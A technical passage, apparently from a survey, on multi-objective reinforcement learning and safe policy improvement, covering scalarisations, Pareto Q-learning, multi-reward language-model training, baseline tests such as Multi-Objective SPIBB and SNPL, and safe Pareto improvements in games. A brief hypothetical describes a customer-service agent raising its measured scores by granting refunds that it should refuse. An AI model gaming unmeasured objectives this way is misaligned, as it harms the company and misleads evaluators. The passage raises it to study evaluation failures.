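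*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the utility function at every time step and adds up the results. Over two steps of White's example, without discounting, alternating gives (3, 0) and then (0, 3), which totals (3, 3), while taking (1, 1) twice totals (2, 2). If utility is the smaller score over the whole run, alternating gets 3 and the steady policy gets 2. If utility is the smaller score at each step, alternating gets 0 in total and the steady policy gets 2. A developer who wants an agent to be "both helpful and safe" has to decide whether this applies to each action, each conversation or the average over all users. OpenAI's safe-completion training applies it to each answer, by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. Multiplying the two scores for each run gives 0 for every run of A, B or their mixture, and 16 for C.

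### Distances, floors and volumes

Other scalarisations can select C without any appeal to single runs. The table applies three rules to the expected scores.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Choice with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A or B, tied at 5 | any mixture of A and B, all tied at 5 |
| Smallest Chebyshev distance from (10, 10) | C | (5, 5) |
| Highest first score with a floor of 3 on the second | C | (7, 3) |

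The Chebyshev method starts from an ideal point made up of the best available score on each objective, here (10, 10). A policy's distance from the ideal is its largest shortfall on any one objective. A and B each fall short by 10 on one objective, while C falls short by 6 on both, so C is closest. If policies can be mixed, a mixture scoring (5, 5) is closer still, at a distance of 5.

The version in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* adds a tiny multiple of the total shortfall to break ties between policies such as (4, 4) and (4, 6), which have the same largest shortfall even though the second dominates the first. It also weights each objective's shortfall. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the distances are 1 for A, 9 for B and 5.4 for C, so the method selects A. A developer can reach every Pareto-optimal policy by varying these weights, including policies that no weighted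 sum selects. But someone still has to choose the weights, and changing the units of a score has the same effect as changing its weight.

The constraint method maximises one score and sets a floor under the others. A floor is often easier to explain than a weight, especially for safety. With a floor of 3 on the second score, A is ruled out and C beats B by 4 to 0 on the first. If mixtures are available, the best option is to follow A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, which gives (7, 3). But this mixture meets the floor only on average, because the second score is 0 in 70% of runs. If the floor must hold in every run, C is again the best choice.

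This method needs only a small amount of randomness. The survey reports a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems with one objective to maximise and M floors. If at least one policy meets all the floors, some optimal policy takes at most M random actions and becomes deterministic after a finite number of steps.

Hypervolume judges a set of policies rather than a single one, so it is useful for checking how well a method has covered the front. Choose a reference point that is worse than every policy, say (−1, −1), and draw a rectangle from it to each score vector. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. The rectangles for A and B are 11 by 1 and 1 by 11, and the one for C is 5 by 5, so their areas are 11, 11 and 25. A and C overlap in an area of 5, B and C in an area of 5, and A and B in an area of 1, which also lies inside C. The total is

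11 + 11 + 25 − 5 − 5 − 1 + 1 = 37.

Without C the total would be 21, so C contributes 16, while A and B contribute 6 each. Together, all the mixtures of A and B cover 71.

These contributions depend heavily on the reference point. From (0, 0), the rectangles for A and B have no area, so only C seems necessary. From (−10, −10), A and B contribute 60 each, and C still contributes 16. Readers therefore need to know the reference point to interpret a reported hypervolume.

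### Pareto Q-learning

The simplest multi-policy methods run a single-policy method many times with different weights. They often find the same policy again, and if they use weighted sums they will never find C. Other methods search for all the policies in a single run. An early example is Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé published in 2014.

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each state and action. Each number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Pareto Q-learning replaces each number with a set of vectors, one for each worthwhile way of continuing.

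1. It updates the average immediate reward for that state and action.
2. It looks up the sets for all the actions available in the next state, pools them and deletes every dominated vector.
3. It stores the remaining vectors as the possible futures of the action the agent took.
4. To get the action's own set, it adds the average immediate reward to each possible future, after any discounting.

Suppose an agent makes two moves, with no discounting. Going left gives a reward of (1, 0) and leads to a choice between (9, 0) and (3, 4). Going right gives (0, 1) and leads to a choice between (0, 9) and (3, 2). The table starts with nothing useful in it, but once the agent has tried the final moves, it holds their reward vectors for each state. Neither vector in either state dominates the other, so the algorithm keeps all four. The next time the agent goes left, the set for "left" becomes (10, 0)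 and (4, 4). The set for "right" becomes (0, 10) and (3, 3) in the same way. When the algorithm pools the two sets for the starting state, it drops (3, 3) because (4, 4) dominates it, which leaves the vectors of A, B and C.

If the user now picks (4, 4), the agent goes left, receives (1, 0) and subtracts it from the target, which leaves (3, 4). It then finds an action worth (3, 4) and takes it. The agent has to keep track of the remaining target because two policies pass through the state on the left, so the state alone does not determine which one the agent is following.

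The algorithm keeps C because it compares only unmixed policies. A user who accepts mixtures and cares about averages does not need C, but C is the reason to use such a method for a user who needs both scores in every run.

The main limitation is that the table needs an entry for every state and action, which is impossible for an agent that sees images or text. The sets can also become very large. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes one remedy, which is to drop a vector when another is within a small margin of it, or better, on every objective. The *Practical Guide* mentions an early attempt to replace the table with a neural network. In newer work, such as *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), one network takes the user's preference as an input and so replaces the whole set.

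### Training language models on several rewards

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers with high predicted reward. A penalty with strength β limits how far it moves from the original model. When there are several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each has its own reward model.

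Weighted sums have a convenient property here. Suppose a developer has trained one specialist model πᵢ for each reward rᵢ. The best specialist gives an answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β), where π_ref is the original model. If we raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight αᵢ and multiply the results, we get something proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp((α₁r₁(y) + … + αₘrₘ(y))/β),

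which is exactly the best model for the weighted sum. A method called MOD uses this to combine specialists while they generate text, so new weights require no new training.

But the weakness of weighted sums remains. For example, three possible answers could have the rewards of A, B and C and be equally likely under the original model. With β = 1 and equal weights, the combined model gives answers A and B a probability of about 42% each and answer C about 16%. The original model gave C 33%, so training for a "balance" of the two rewards has made the balanced answer less likely.

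Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, address a related problem, which is how to use scalarisations other than the weighted sum without training a new model each time. They combine the expected rewards z₁, …, zₘ as

(α₁z₁^p + … + αₘzₘ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1.

When p = 1, this is a weighted sum. Lower values of p put more emphasis on the worst score, and in the limit as p goes to −∞, only that score counts. With equal weights and p = 1/2, A and B each get 2.5 and C gets 4.

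The user sets a level c that this combined score should reach, and the vectors that reach it form a target set. The method then repeatedly finds the best model for the current weights, averages the expected rewards of all models found so far, and sets new weights that point from this average towards the nearest point of the target set. Suppose the target is at least 5 on both scores and the first model found is A, which scores (10, 0). The nearest target point is (10, 5), so all the weight goes to the second score, and the next model is B, which scores (0, 10). The average is now (5, 5), which is in the target set.

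The theoretical version of the algorithm returns an average of all the models it has found, which in this example is the even mixture of A and B. It is therefore a method for scalarised expected returns and, as described above, a model can meet a target for average harmlessness and still give some very harmful answers.

Xiong and Singh experimented with Llama 2 7B, the small model from the game experiments. They trained specialists for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour using publicly available reward models. They then ran a practical version of their method for seven rounds, estimating the expected rewards from 100 samples and combining the specialists with MOD. They compared it with plain MOD, "rewarded soups" (averaging the specialists' parameters), and a model trained directly on the combined reward of each answer. The table shows the distance from the target set for p = 1/2 and c =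 0.5, where lower is better.

| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Projection | MOD | Rewarded soups | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

The projection method is closest to the target in every row, often by a wide margin. Its advantage is smaller for harmlessness and humour, where the projection method clearly beats MOD at two of the five weightings. At the other three the gap is 0.006 or less, and MOD is slightly ahead at one.

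In the practical version of the method, every model it produces is a MOD combination with some set of weights, so these results do not show that it reaches policies that weighted sums cannot. It improves on plain MOD by finding better weights for the target, and a developer who tried many weights with MOD might do about as well. Finding them automatically is still useful, since with several objectives there are many weights to try.

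The poor results for direct training also need careful interpretation. Xiong and Singh suggest that its learning signal may vanish when rewards are negative, because the method has to treat negative rewards as zero. Another possible reason is that the training goal differs from the evaluation goal, since direct training applies the scalarisation to each answer, while the distance in the table depends on average rewards.

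A further test judged methods by their lowest score and compared the projection method with a rival that trains directly to raise the smallest expected reward. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method scored (0.034, 0.497) and the rival (−0.135, 0.393), so the projection method dominates. On harmlessness and humour, the scores were (1.097, 1.297) and (1.530, 1.146). Neither dominates, but the rival wins by the test's standard because its minimum is higher, 1.146 against 1.097. Xiong and Singh nevertheless describe their projection method's performance as better overall. With one result for each side and no margins of error, a gap of 0.049 could easily be noise. All these scores also come from reward models, whose ratings may differ from users' judgements of the answers.

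## Pareto improvement over a baseline as a test of safe change

One way to decide whether a new policy should replace the baseline, the policy already in use, is to accept it only if it scores at least as high as the baseline on every objective. Any Pareto improvement passes this test, and so does a policy that ties with the baseline on every objective. Like Pareto dominance, the test does not require weights on the objectives, so it appeals to people who cannot agree on them.

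### The argument and its premises

The case for treating this as a test of safety runs as follows.

1. The baseline is acceptable.
2. The scores cover everything that matters.
3. The evaluators have measured the scores well enough.
4. Expected scores are what counts.
5. Therefore a change that lowers no score is acceptable, whatever the right weights are.

The premises are open to doubt, but the step that removes the weights has a short proof. Call a scalarisation f non-decreasing if raising a score never lowers f. Weighted sums with non-negative weights are non-decreasing, and so is the rule that looks only at the worst score. If u is the new policy's score vector and v is the baseline's, then

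uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i exactly when f(u) ≥ f(v) for every non-decreasing f.

Suppose u is at least as high as v on every score. Raising v's scores to match u's one at a time never lowers a non-decreasing f, so f(u) ≥ f(v). Conversely, suppose f(u) ≥ f(v) for every non-decreasing f. For each objective i, the rule that counts only that objective is non-decreasing, so uᵢ ≥ vᵢ.

A developer who uses the test therefore doesn't need to know the weights, or even whether a weighted sum is the right kind of rule. The drawback is that the test protects people with extreme preferences, including someone who cares about only one score. In the earlier example with marks for success and safety, a switch from R (65, 88) to Q (80, 85) fails the test. With a weight of w on success and 1 − w on safety, the switch changes the weighted sum by 15w − 3(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is above 1/6.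 If everyone involved gives success more than a sixth of the weight, the test rejects a change they all favour.

### Multi-Objective SPIBB

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) turned the test into a training method. SPIBB stands for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". The method is meant for developers who have records of a baseline policy in use and want a better policy, but cannot try anything out before deployment. This is common in medicine, where experiments on patients are dangerous.

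Write J_k(π) for the expected score of policy π on objective k, and π_b for the baseline. The method looks for policies that satisfy

P( J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every objective k, given the data ) > 1 − δ.

The user sets the tolerance ζ and the permitted risk of error δ. The user also supplies weights, but these only affect the choice among policies that pass the test. If the weights are wrong, the baseline still limits the damage. Satija and colleagues point out that a test on the weighted sum would lack this protection. With equal weights, a policy that gained 10 on one objective and lost 3 on another would count as an improvement.

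The difficulty is that the data show mainly what happens when the baseline acts. If the baseline took some action only twice and both attempts went well, a naive method will conclude that the action is excellent. The original SPIBB rule, as Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, describe it, is to copy the baseline's probability for any action that appears too rarely in a given state. Multi-Objective SPIBB uses a softer version. In every state x, the new policy must satisfy

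Σₐ e(x, a) |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε,

where π(a|x) is the probability of taking action a, and e(x, a) is a bound on the error in what the data show about that action. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the policy can move further where data are plentiful.

Each objective has its own constraint. An action's advantage on an objective is the gain or loss in score from taking that action once and then returning to the baseline, compared with following the baseline throughout. In every state, the new policy's average advantage must be at least zero on every objective. These constraints prevent losses in the fitted model of the environment, because the difference between two policies' scores is a sum of these average advantages over the states that the new policy visits. They are stricter than necessary, because they don't allow a gain in one state to offset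 a small loss in another.

Both constraints become linear once we split the absolute values into increases and decreases, so a standard linear program can find the best probabilities for each state. The following example uses invented numbers for a state with three actions and two objectives.

| Action | Baseline probability | Advantage on the task | Advantage on safety | Error bound e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
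| a | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.4 | +1 | +1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | +2 | −2 | 0.5 |

A user who puts all the weight on the task would always choose c, which gains 2 on the task and loses 2 on safety. With the advantage constraints, the best choice is b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, which gains 1.33 on the task and leaves safety unchanged. If we also limit departures from the baseline with ε = 0.1, the best choice becomes b with probability 0.75 and c with probability 0.25, because there is too little data on c to justify using it more. The task gain falls to 1.25, and safety improves by 0.25.

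### What the guarantee is worth

Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's score on each objective falls short of the baseline's by at most

ε v_max / (1 − γ),

where v_max is the largest possible score and γ is the discount factor. Their experiments use γ = 0.99, so the permitted loss is 100 × ε × v_max. Scores lie between −v_max and v_max, and no policy can be worse than another by more than 2 v_max. The guarantee therefore rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.02. At ε = 0.01, the smallest of the three fixed settings in the main experiment, it still permits a loss as large as v_max. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, but it also keeps the new policy very close to the baseline unless there is a great deal of data.

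The proof also has a gap. It applies a theorem from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) to each objective separately. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that the algorithms in that earlier paper are not provably safe. One reason is that they do not always satisfy the advantage constraint, which Multi-Objective SPIBB does enforce. But the theorem also relies on an error bound for values calculated from a fitted model, and Scholl and colleagues knew of no way to justify that bound. Their corrected theorem instead uses averages of the returns observed after each action, so it does not cover Multi-Objective SPIBB as it stands, which uses the fitted model. They also found that even the corrected guarantees need huge amounts of data to be useful.

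None of this means that the method is unsafe in practice, but the case for it has to rest mainly on experiments.

### Results on grids and in intensive care

The first experiment uses a 10-by-10 grid with randomly placed pits. The agent scores on one objective for reaching the far corner quickly and loses a point on the other for each step in a pit. Satija and colleagues generated 100 such grids and collected between 10 and 2,000 runs of a baseline policy on each. A method fails if its policy is worse than the baseline on either objective. The researchers allowed a 10% risk of failure.

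Maximising the weighted sum in the fitted model failed often, however much data there was. Adding the advantage constraints helped, but failures were still common when data were scarce because the estimates were poor. Satija and colleagues report failure rates below 10% at every dataset size for both the full method, Multi-Objective SPIBB, and an alternative, MO-HCPI. Multi-Objective SPIBB failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1. MO-HCPI trains a policy on part of the data, tests every objective on the rest, and keeps the baseline if nothing passes. With ε tuned, Multi-Objective SPIBB improved on the baseline more than MO-HCPI did with the same data.

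In a further test with each kind of pit as a separate objective, both methods became very cautious beyond 17 objectives and often could do no better than keep the baseline. We would expect this because dominance becomes rarer as objectives are added.

The second experiment uses hospital records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chooses doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One objective rewards survival, and the other penalises treatments that clinicians used fewer than ten times in the same kind of situation. The table gives estimated scores for some of the policies.

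| Policy | Weights (survival, common practice) | Survival, higher is better | Rare-treatment penalty, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 1, 0 | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| With advantage constraints | 1, 0 | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 1, 0 | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Weighted sum only | 1, 1 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 1, 1 | 86.77 | 2.53 |

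When all the weight is on survival, only Multi-Objective SPIBB passes in this table, and it barely changes anything. With equal weights, it scores 20 points higher on survival than it does with all the weight there, and its penalty is much lower. So the policy it found when maximising survival alone is dominated by another policy it could have used. This is probably because Satija and colleagues tuned ε separately for each set of weights, and with all the weight on survival, only a very tight limit kept the penalty down.

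These scores are estimates from old records, since nobody treated patients with the new policies, and Satija and colleagues warn that the policies are not ready for use. Whether a policy passes can depend on the estimator. The policy with advantage constraints fails with the penalty of 15.18 reported in the table, but just passes with the 13.56 that a second estimator gives. For Multi-Objective SPIBB, the margin of 0.16 on the penalty is smaller than the standard deviation between random splits of the data. The runs also set δ = 1, which makes the formal guarantee vacuous, since it then holds with probability at least zero.

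### Improvements that are only noise

Suppose a candidate policy is exactly as good as a baseline whose scores are known, and evaluators measure the candidate on two scores with independent noise. The noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the candidate looks better on both with probability 1/4. If the developer tries ten such candidates, the chance that at least one looks like a Pareto improvement is 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%.

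A stricter test of each score, called a non-inferiority test, reduces this risk. The evaluators accept a score only if the data rule out a loss larger than some margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rules that Spotify uses for product experiments, where some measures must improve and others, called guardrails, must not get worse. They show that adding guardrails does not require a stricter significance level for each non-inferiority test. Suppose a change causes an unacceptable loss on one guardrail. It can pass only if that guardrail's test wrongly accepts it. If that happens 5% of the time, adding other guardrails cannot raise the chance that the change passes above 5%.

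More guardrails make it harder to approve good changes. If each of ten independent tests correctly passes a harmless change 80% of the time, all ten pass it only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the experiment's power, its chance of approving a good change, which usually means collecting more data. Testing more candidates, by contrast, makes a wrong approval more likely. If ten independent candidates each have a 5% chance of being wrongly approved, at least one will be about 40% of the time.

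### SNPL and the search through many candidates

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, address this last problem, which is serious when a developer has thousands of candidates and the differences between them are small. The developer names one goal outcome to maximise and a set of guardrail outcomes to protect. If V_j(π) is the average of outcome j under policy π, and π₀ is the baseline, the chosen policy must satisfy

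V_j(π) ≥ (1 + w_j) V_j(π₀) for every guardrail j,

with probability at least 1 − α. Here w_j is zero or negative, so w_j = −0.05 permits a 5% fall. The goal can also be a guardrail with w_j = 0, and then the method must show with high confidence that it does not fall either. An outcome that is not on the list of guardrails has no protection.

The usual ways to avoid selecting a policy that only did well by chance have drawbacks. The developer can choose a policy on half the data and test it on the other half, which makes the choice noisier and the test weaker. Or the developer can use all the data and correct for the number of candidates, which makes the test very hard to pass when there are thousands. SNPL ("safe noisy policy learning") works in stages.

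1. For each candidate, it calculates a cautious lower estimate of how far each guardrail is above its limit, and takes the worst of these.
2. It adds random noise to this figure and to the pass mark, and shortlists the candidates that pass, up to a maximum number.
3. It tests the shortlist again on the same data without the noise, at a slightly stricter error level.
4. It returns the candidate with the highest estimated goal outcome among those that pass, or the baseline if none does.

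The noise limits how much any one person's data can affect the shortlist. This idea comes from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics without exposing individuals. Because of this limit, the developer can reuse the data for the final test with only a small correction, which depends on the length of the shortlist rather than the number of candidates.

Cho and colleagues tried the method on an experiment in which a technology company sent text messages to some users at random. The method chose among 2,949 candidate policies for deciding who should get messages. The guardrails were no fall in user retention and at most a 50% rise in the cost of messages. In simulations with 12,000 observations, the version of SNPL with guarantees for any sample size found an acceptable improvement 99.3% of the time, against at most 34% for the alternatives. None of the policies it returned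 broke a guardrail. With small samples, one data-splitting method that used approximate guarantees broke a guardrail in up to 44% of the cases where it returned a new policy.

SNPL is less useful when the differences between policies are easy to see. In synthetic data of this kind with 2,500 candidate policies, it found an improvement 20% of the time, while the standard correction for testing many candidates found one 54% of the time.

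A rule that accepts up to 50% more cost for better retention is also no longer a test for Pareto improvement. Someone at the company judged that trade acceptable, and the argument from dominance was supposed to avoid such judgements. It is hard to do without some tolerance, because no finite experiment can prove that a score has not fallen at all. But a larger tolerance makes the result depend more on whoever set it.

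### Scores that nobody measured

Suppose a change moves an agent's scores on three objectives from (5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 1), and the evaluators measure only the first two. The change looks like a Pareto improvement, and every non-decreasing function of the measured scores rates the new agent at least as high as the old one. But with equal weights on all three objectives, the total falls from 15 to 13.

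Training makes this sort of loss more likely than chance alone would. A customer-service agent scored on resolved complaints and politeness can raise both scores by granting refunds that it should refuse. If nobody scores the cost of refunds, the agent will pass the test even though the company loses money on them. Scale can have a similar effect. A cheaper agent with the same rate of harm per task may do ten times as many tasks, and so ten times as much harm in total.

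Adding the missing score prevents only harms that somebody has thought of, and a long list of scores blocks most changes. A broad substitute for the missing score may work better. In the sepsis study, common practice was to give no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 types of patient state. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those 722 states. Multi-Objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in only 93, although neither of its objectives was specific to vasopressors, because the penalty on rare treatments discouraged unusual decisions in general.

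Limiting departures from the baseline also gives some protection. A policy that acts almost exactly like the baseline cannot change any bounded score by much, even one that nobody measures. But SPIBB relaxes its limit as data accumulate, and more data on the measured scores provide no evidence that the unmeasured ones are safe.

Averages can hide losses to one group of users, just as they can hide very bad single runs. Evaluators can treat each group's result as a separate objective, though this again makes the test harder to pass.

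### Small losses that add up

A tolerance that is harmless for one update may be harmful if a developer applies it repeatedly. If each of 50 updates is allowed to lower a score by 1% from the previous version, the last version can end up with about 60% of the original score (0.99⁵⁰).

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem for medical software whose makers want to install updates without a new review each time. It calls the gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In its framework, an update is acceptable if it is no worse than a reference version on every measure, within a margin, and better on at least one.

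Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not prevent the decline. Suppose software detects 87% of blocked arteries and correctly clears 89% of healthy patients, and the test allows a margin of one point on each measure. One update gains 0.1 points on detection and loses 1 on clearing healthy patients. The next does the reverse. Each update passes against the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 0.9 points. After 20 such updates the software is at 78% and 80%, so the original dominates it by 9 points on each measure. With no margin and exact measurements this could not happen, because each version would be at least as good as all earlier ones on both measures.

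Comparing every update with the original version instead limits the total decline to one margin below the original. But it also allows updates that undo earlier gains. If detection has risen from 87% to 95%, an update that lowers it to 86% still passes. A careful developer would compare each update with both the original and the current version.

Errors accumulate as tolerances do. If each of 50 approvals has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 92%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep was common under simple rules that ignored this accumulation. Procedures that controlled errors over the whole sequence of updates greatly reduced bio-creep while still approving most of the beneficial changes.

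### How much depends on the baseline

A Pareto improvement over a bad baseline can still be unsafe. Suppose a company runs an agent that leaks customers' data once a week. A replacement that is faster and leaks just as often is a Pareto improvement, so it passes the test despite the leaks. A developer can also make the test easier to pass by choosing an old or weak baseline. The argument that a Pareto improvement is safe assumes that the baseline is acceptable, which comparing scores cannot establish.

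The test can also be too strict. In the game experiments, it would reject the harm penalty, which prevented many violations for a loss of about two points. The test favours whatever is already in place, because it rejects any change that worsens one objective, however much the change improves the others. If the current agent does a lot of harm in return for slightly better performance, a change that greatly reduced the harm would still fail if it lowered performance at all.

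The baseline may also lack an exact description. Clinicians do not follow a written policy, so a developer has to estimate one from records. Simão and colleagues prove that SPIBB's guarantees still hold with an estimated baseline, but with a larger tolerance, and in their experiments the estimation caused little loss of performance. For a problem the size of the sepsis study, however, the added tolerance in their formula exceeds the greatest possible difference in performance between two policies, so the formal guarantee again gives no useful bound.

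### Fixed thresholds

The alternative is to set limits that do not depend on the current policy. The table applies several rules to the agents from the earlier example, with R (65, 88) as the baseline and P (70, 90), Q (80, 85) and S (80, 80) as candidates.

| Rule | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|
| No score below R's | P |
| Safety of at least 80 | P, Q and S |
| Safety of at least 85 | P and Q |
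| Safety of at least 92 | none |

If the baseline scored (60, 40) instead, the first rule would accept all three candidates, and the others would give the same results as before. A poor baseline therefore doesn't weaken a threshold, which also permits large gains in exchange for a small loss of safety. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the table shows how much that choice affects the results. Strict exclusion can also make results worse. When Satija and colleagues removed every treatment with fewer than 100 appearances from the sepsis data, the survival-only policy scored 11.26 on survival, below the clinicians' 65.95. Keeping those treatments and penalising them under a separate objective gave 86.75.

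Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit on each kind of cost during training and look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal among those within the limits. They object to treating safety as just another objective, because whether the resulting policy is safe then depends on the weights. A developer has to apply the limits before finding the Pareto front. Suppose an unsafe policy scores (80, 80) on speed and accuracy, and a safe one scores (75, 75). A developer who finds the front first will drop the safe policy because the unsafe one beats it on both objectives, and will then lose the unsafe policy too when removing those that exceed the limits.

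The theory also covers the learning period, when an agent has to try unfamiliar actions. If the developer knows at least one policy that stays strictly within all the limits, such as a very cautious driving controller, then with high probability no policy the agent runs while learning exceeds a limit. The known policy serves only as a safe place to start, and the final policy does not have to match it on every objective. If the developer knows no such policy, the agent may exceed the limits at first, but the total excess stays below a fixed amount however long learning continues.

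A developer might combine the two approaches by setting firm limits on the worst harms and using the baseline test to catch unexpected losses elsewhere. The baseline always passes its own test, so a method that relies on that test alone will always leave something to deploy, even if every available agent is too dangerous. Firm limits may rule out every agent, as they should in that case.

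## Pareto improvements that hold however a game is played

A baseline test compares a new policy with one whose scores evaluators can estimate. When two players bargain, each score in the score vector belongs to a different player, and the baseline is whatever they would do without an agreement. The players may have different expectations about what that would be. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however the game would have been played, so the players can accept it without agreeing on what would have happened.

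### When no single agreement looks better to both

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. Suppose that if both dare, they collide and get −9 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each.

If each player is confident that the other will swerve, both will refuse a coin toss to decide who dares, because the toss is worth 3 to each on average and both expect 5 from playing. They can't both be right, but no available outcome gives 5 to each of them, so no single agreement looks better to both than playing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that a player who privately expects less has a reason to claim to expect 5, because the claim pressures the other to swerve.

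### Chicken with Concede

Their main example gives player 2 a third action, Concede. Player 1 chooses the row, and player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 would never choose Concede, because Swerve gives them a higher payoff whatever player 1 does. But Concede produces a total payoff of 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6. The players can use this extra value if they can make binding promises.

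They agree to play a token game first. Each privately writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips at the same time. The slips do nothing by themselves, but the players have promised to act in the real game according to them.

| Slips (player 1, player 2) | What the players then do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Swerve | play (Dare, Concede); player 1 pays player 2 three | 5, 3 |
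| Swerve, Dare | play (Dare, Concede); player 1 pays player 2 five | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | play (Dare, Concede); player 1 pays player 2 four | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Dare | both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 on average |

Arranged like the original, the token game is:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Token Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

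Every payoff v is now 0.5v + 2.5, so (−9, −9) becomes (−2, −2), (5, 1) becomes (5, 3), and (3, 3) becomes (4, 4). The gain is 0.5(5 − v), which is 7 for a player in a collision, 2 for a player who swerves alone and 0 for a player who dares alone. A player therefore expects to gain by agreeing unless they are certain of getting 5, in which case they lose nothing.

The outcome of two "Dare" slips in the token game has to stay bad enough to leave the choice between daring and swerving as it was in the original game. Suppose the players instead promised to share the 8 equally after two "Dare" slips, for payoffs of (4, 4). Then "Dare" would be the better slip whatever the other player wrote, so both would write it, and a player who would have won 5 in the original game would end up with 4. In the original game, daring has the higher average payoff when the chance that the other player dares is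 below 1/6, and token payoffs of 0.5v + 2.5 keep that threshold.

### The two assumptions

The argument rests on two assumptions about how people play.

1. Players do not choose strictly dominated actions, and removing such an action does not change how they play the rest of the game.
2. Players play games of the same structure in the same way.

Two games are isomorphic, or have the same structure, when their actions match up one to one and a player's payoff of v in one game becomes mv + b in the other. The constants m > 0 and b may differ between players. This changes only the unit and zero point of a player's payoffs, which makes no difference to someone who maximises expected payoff.

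The first assumption removes Concede, leaving ordinary Chicken. The second matches each outcome of Chicken with its token version. If the players would have collided, they both write "Dare", and if player 1 would have won, player 1 wins the token game too. Neither assumption determines which outcome will occur.

### Delegated games

The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). In the paper, principals delegate a game to representatives whose judgement they trust, but they cannot say how the representatives will play it. In one example, two countries dispute a desert with oil, and each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send the military. Sending the military is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both send it. If both also demand the desert, they go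 to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to stay unarmed and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the armed game, so they should make the same demands. But two unarmed demands are really worth 1 to each country, so this outcome is now harmless instead of a war, and the commissions still have as much reason to avoid it. This is an advantage over the Chicken example, where the players choose for themselves and the collision has to hurt them.

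Write Π(G) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in game G, and u for the principals' true payoffs. Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every principal, with certainty.

Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional, because a country that disarmed alone would be defenseless against the other. The instruction could be to play the unarmed game if the other side's instruction is analogous, and otherwise to arm and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that instructions of this kind can form an equilibrium, in which neither principal gains by changing only its own instruction. The proof assumes that the default gives each principal at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

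Sometimes one principal can achieve such an improvement alone. In another example from the paper, two robots share a resource, and the second restricts access because the first would steal. The first robot's owner forbids stealing and adjusts the robot's goals to preserve the structure of the remaining choices. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both owners gain at least one point in every outcome.

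Working out whether a change is safe can be hard. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) allows arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond. It shows that deriving safe improvements from these assumptions is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

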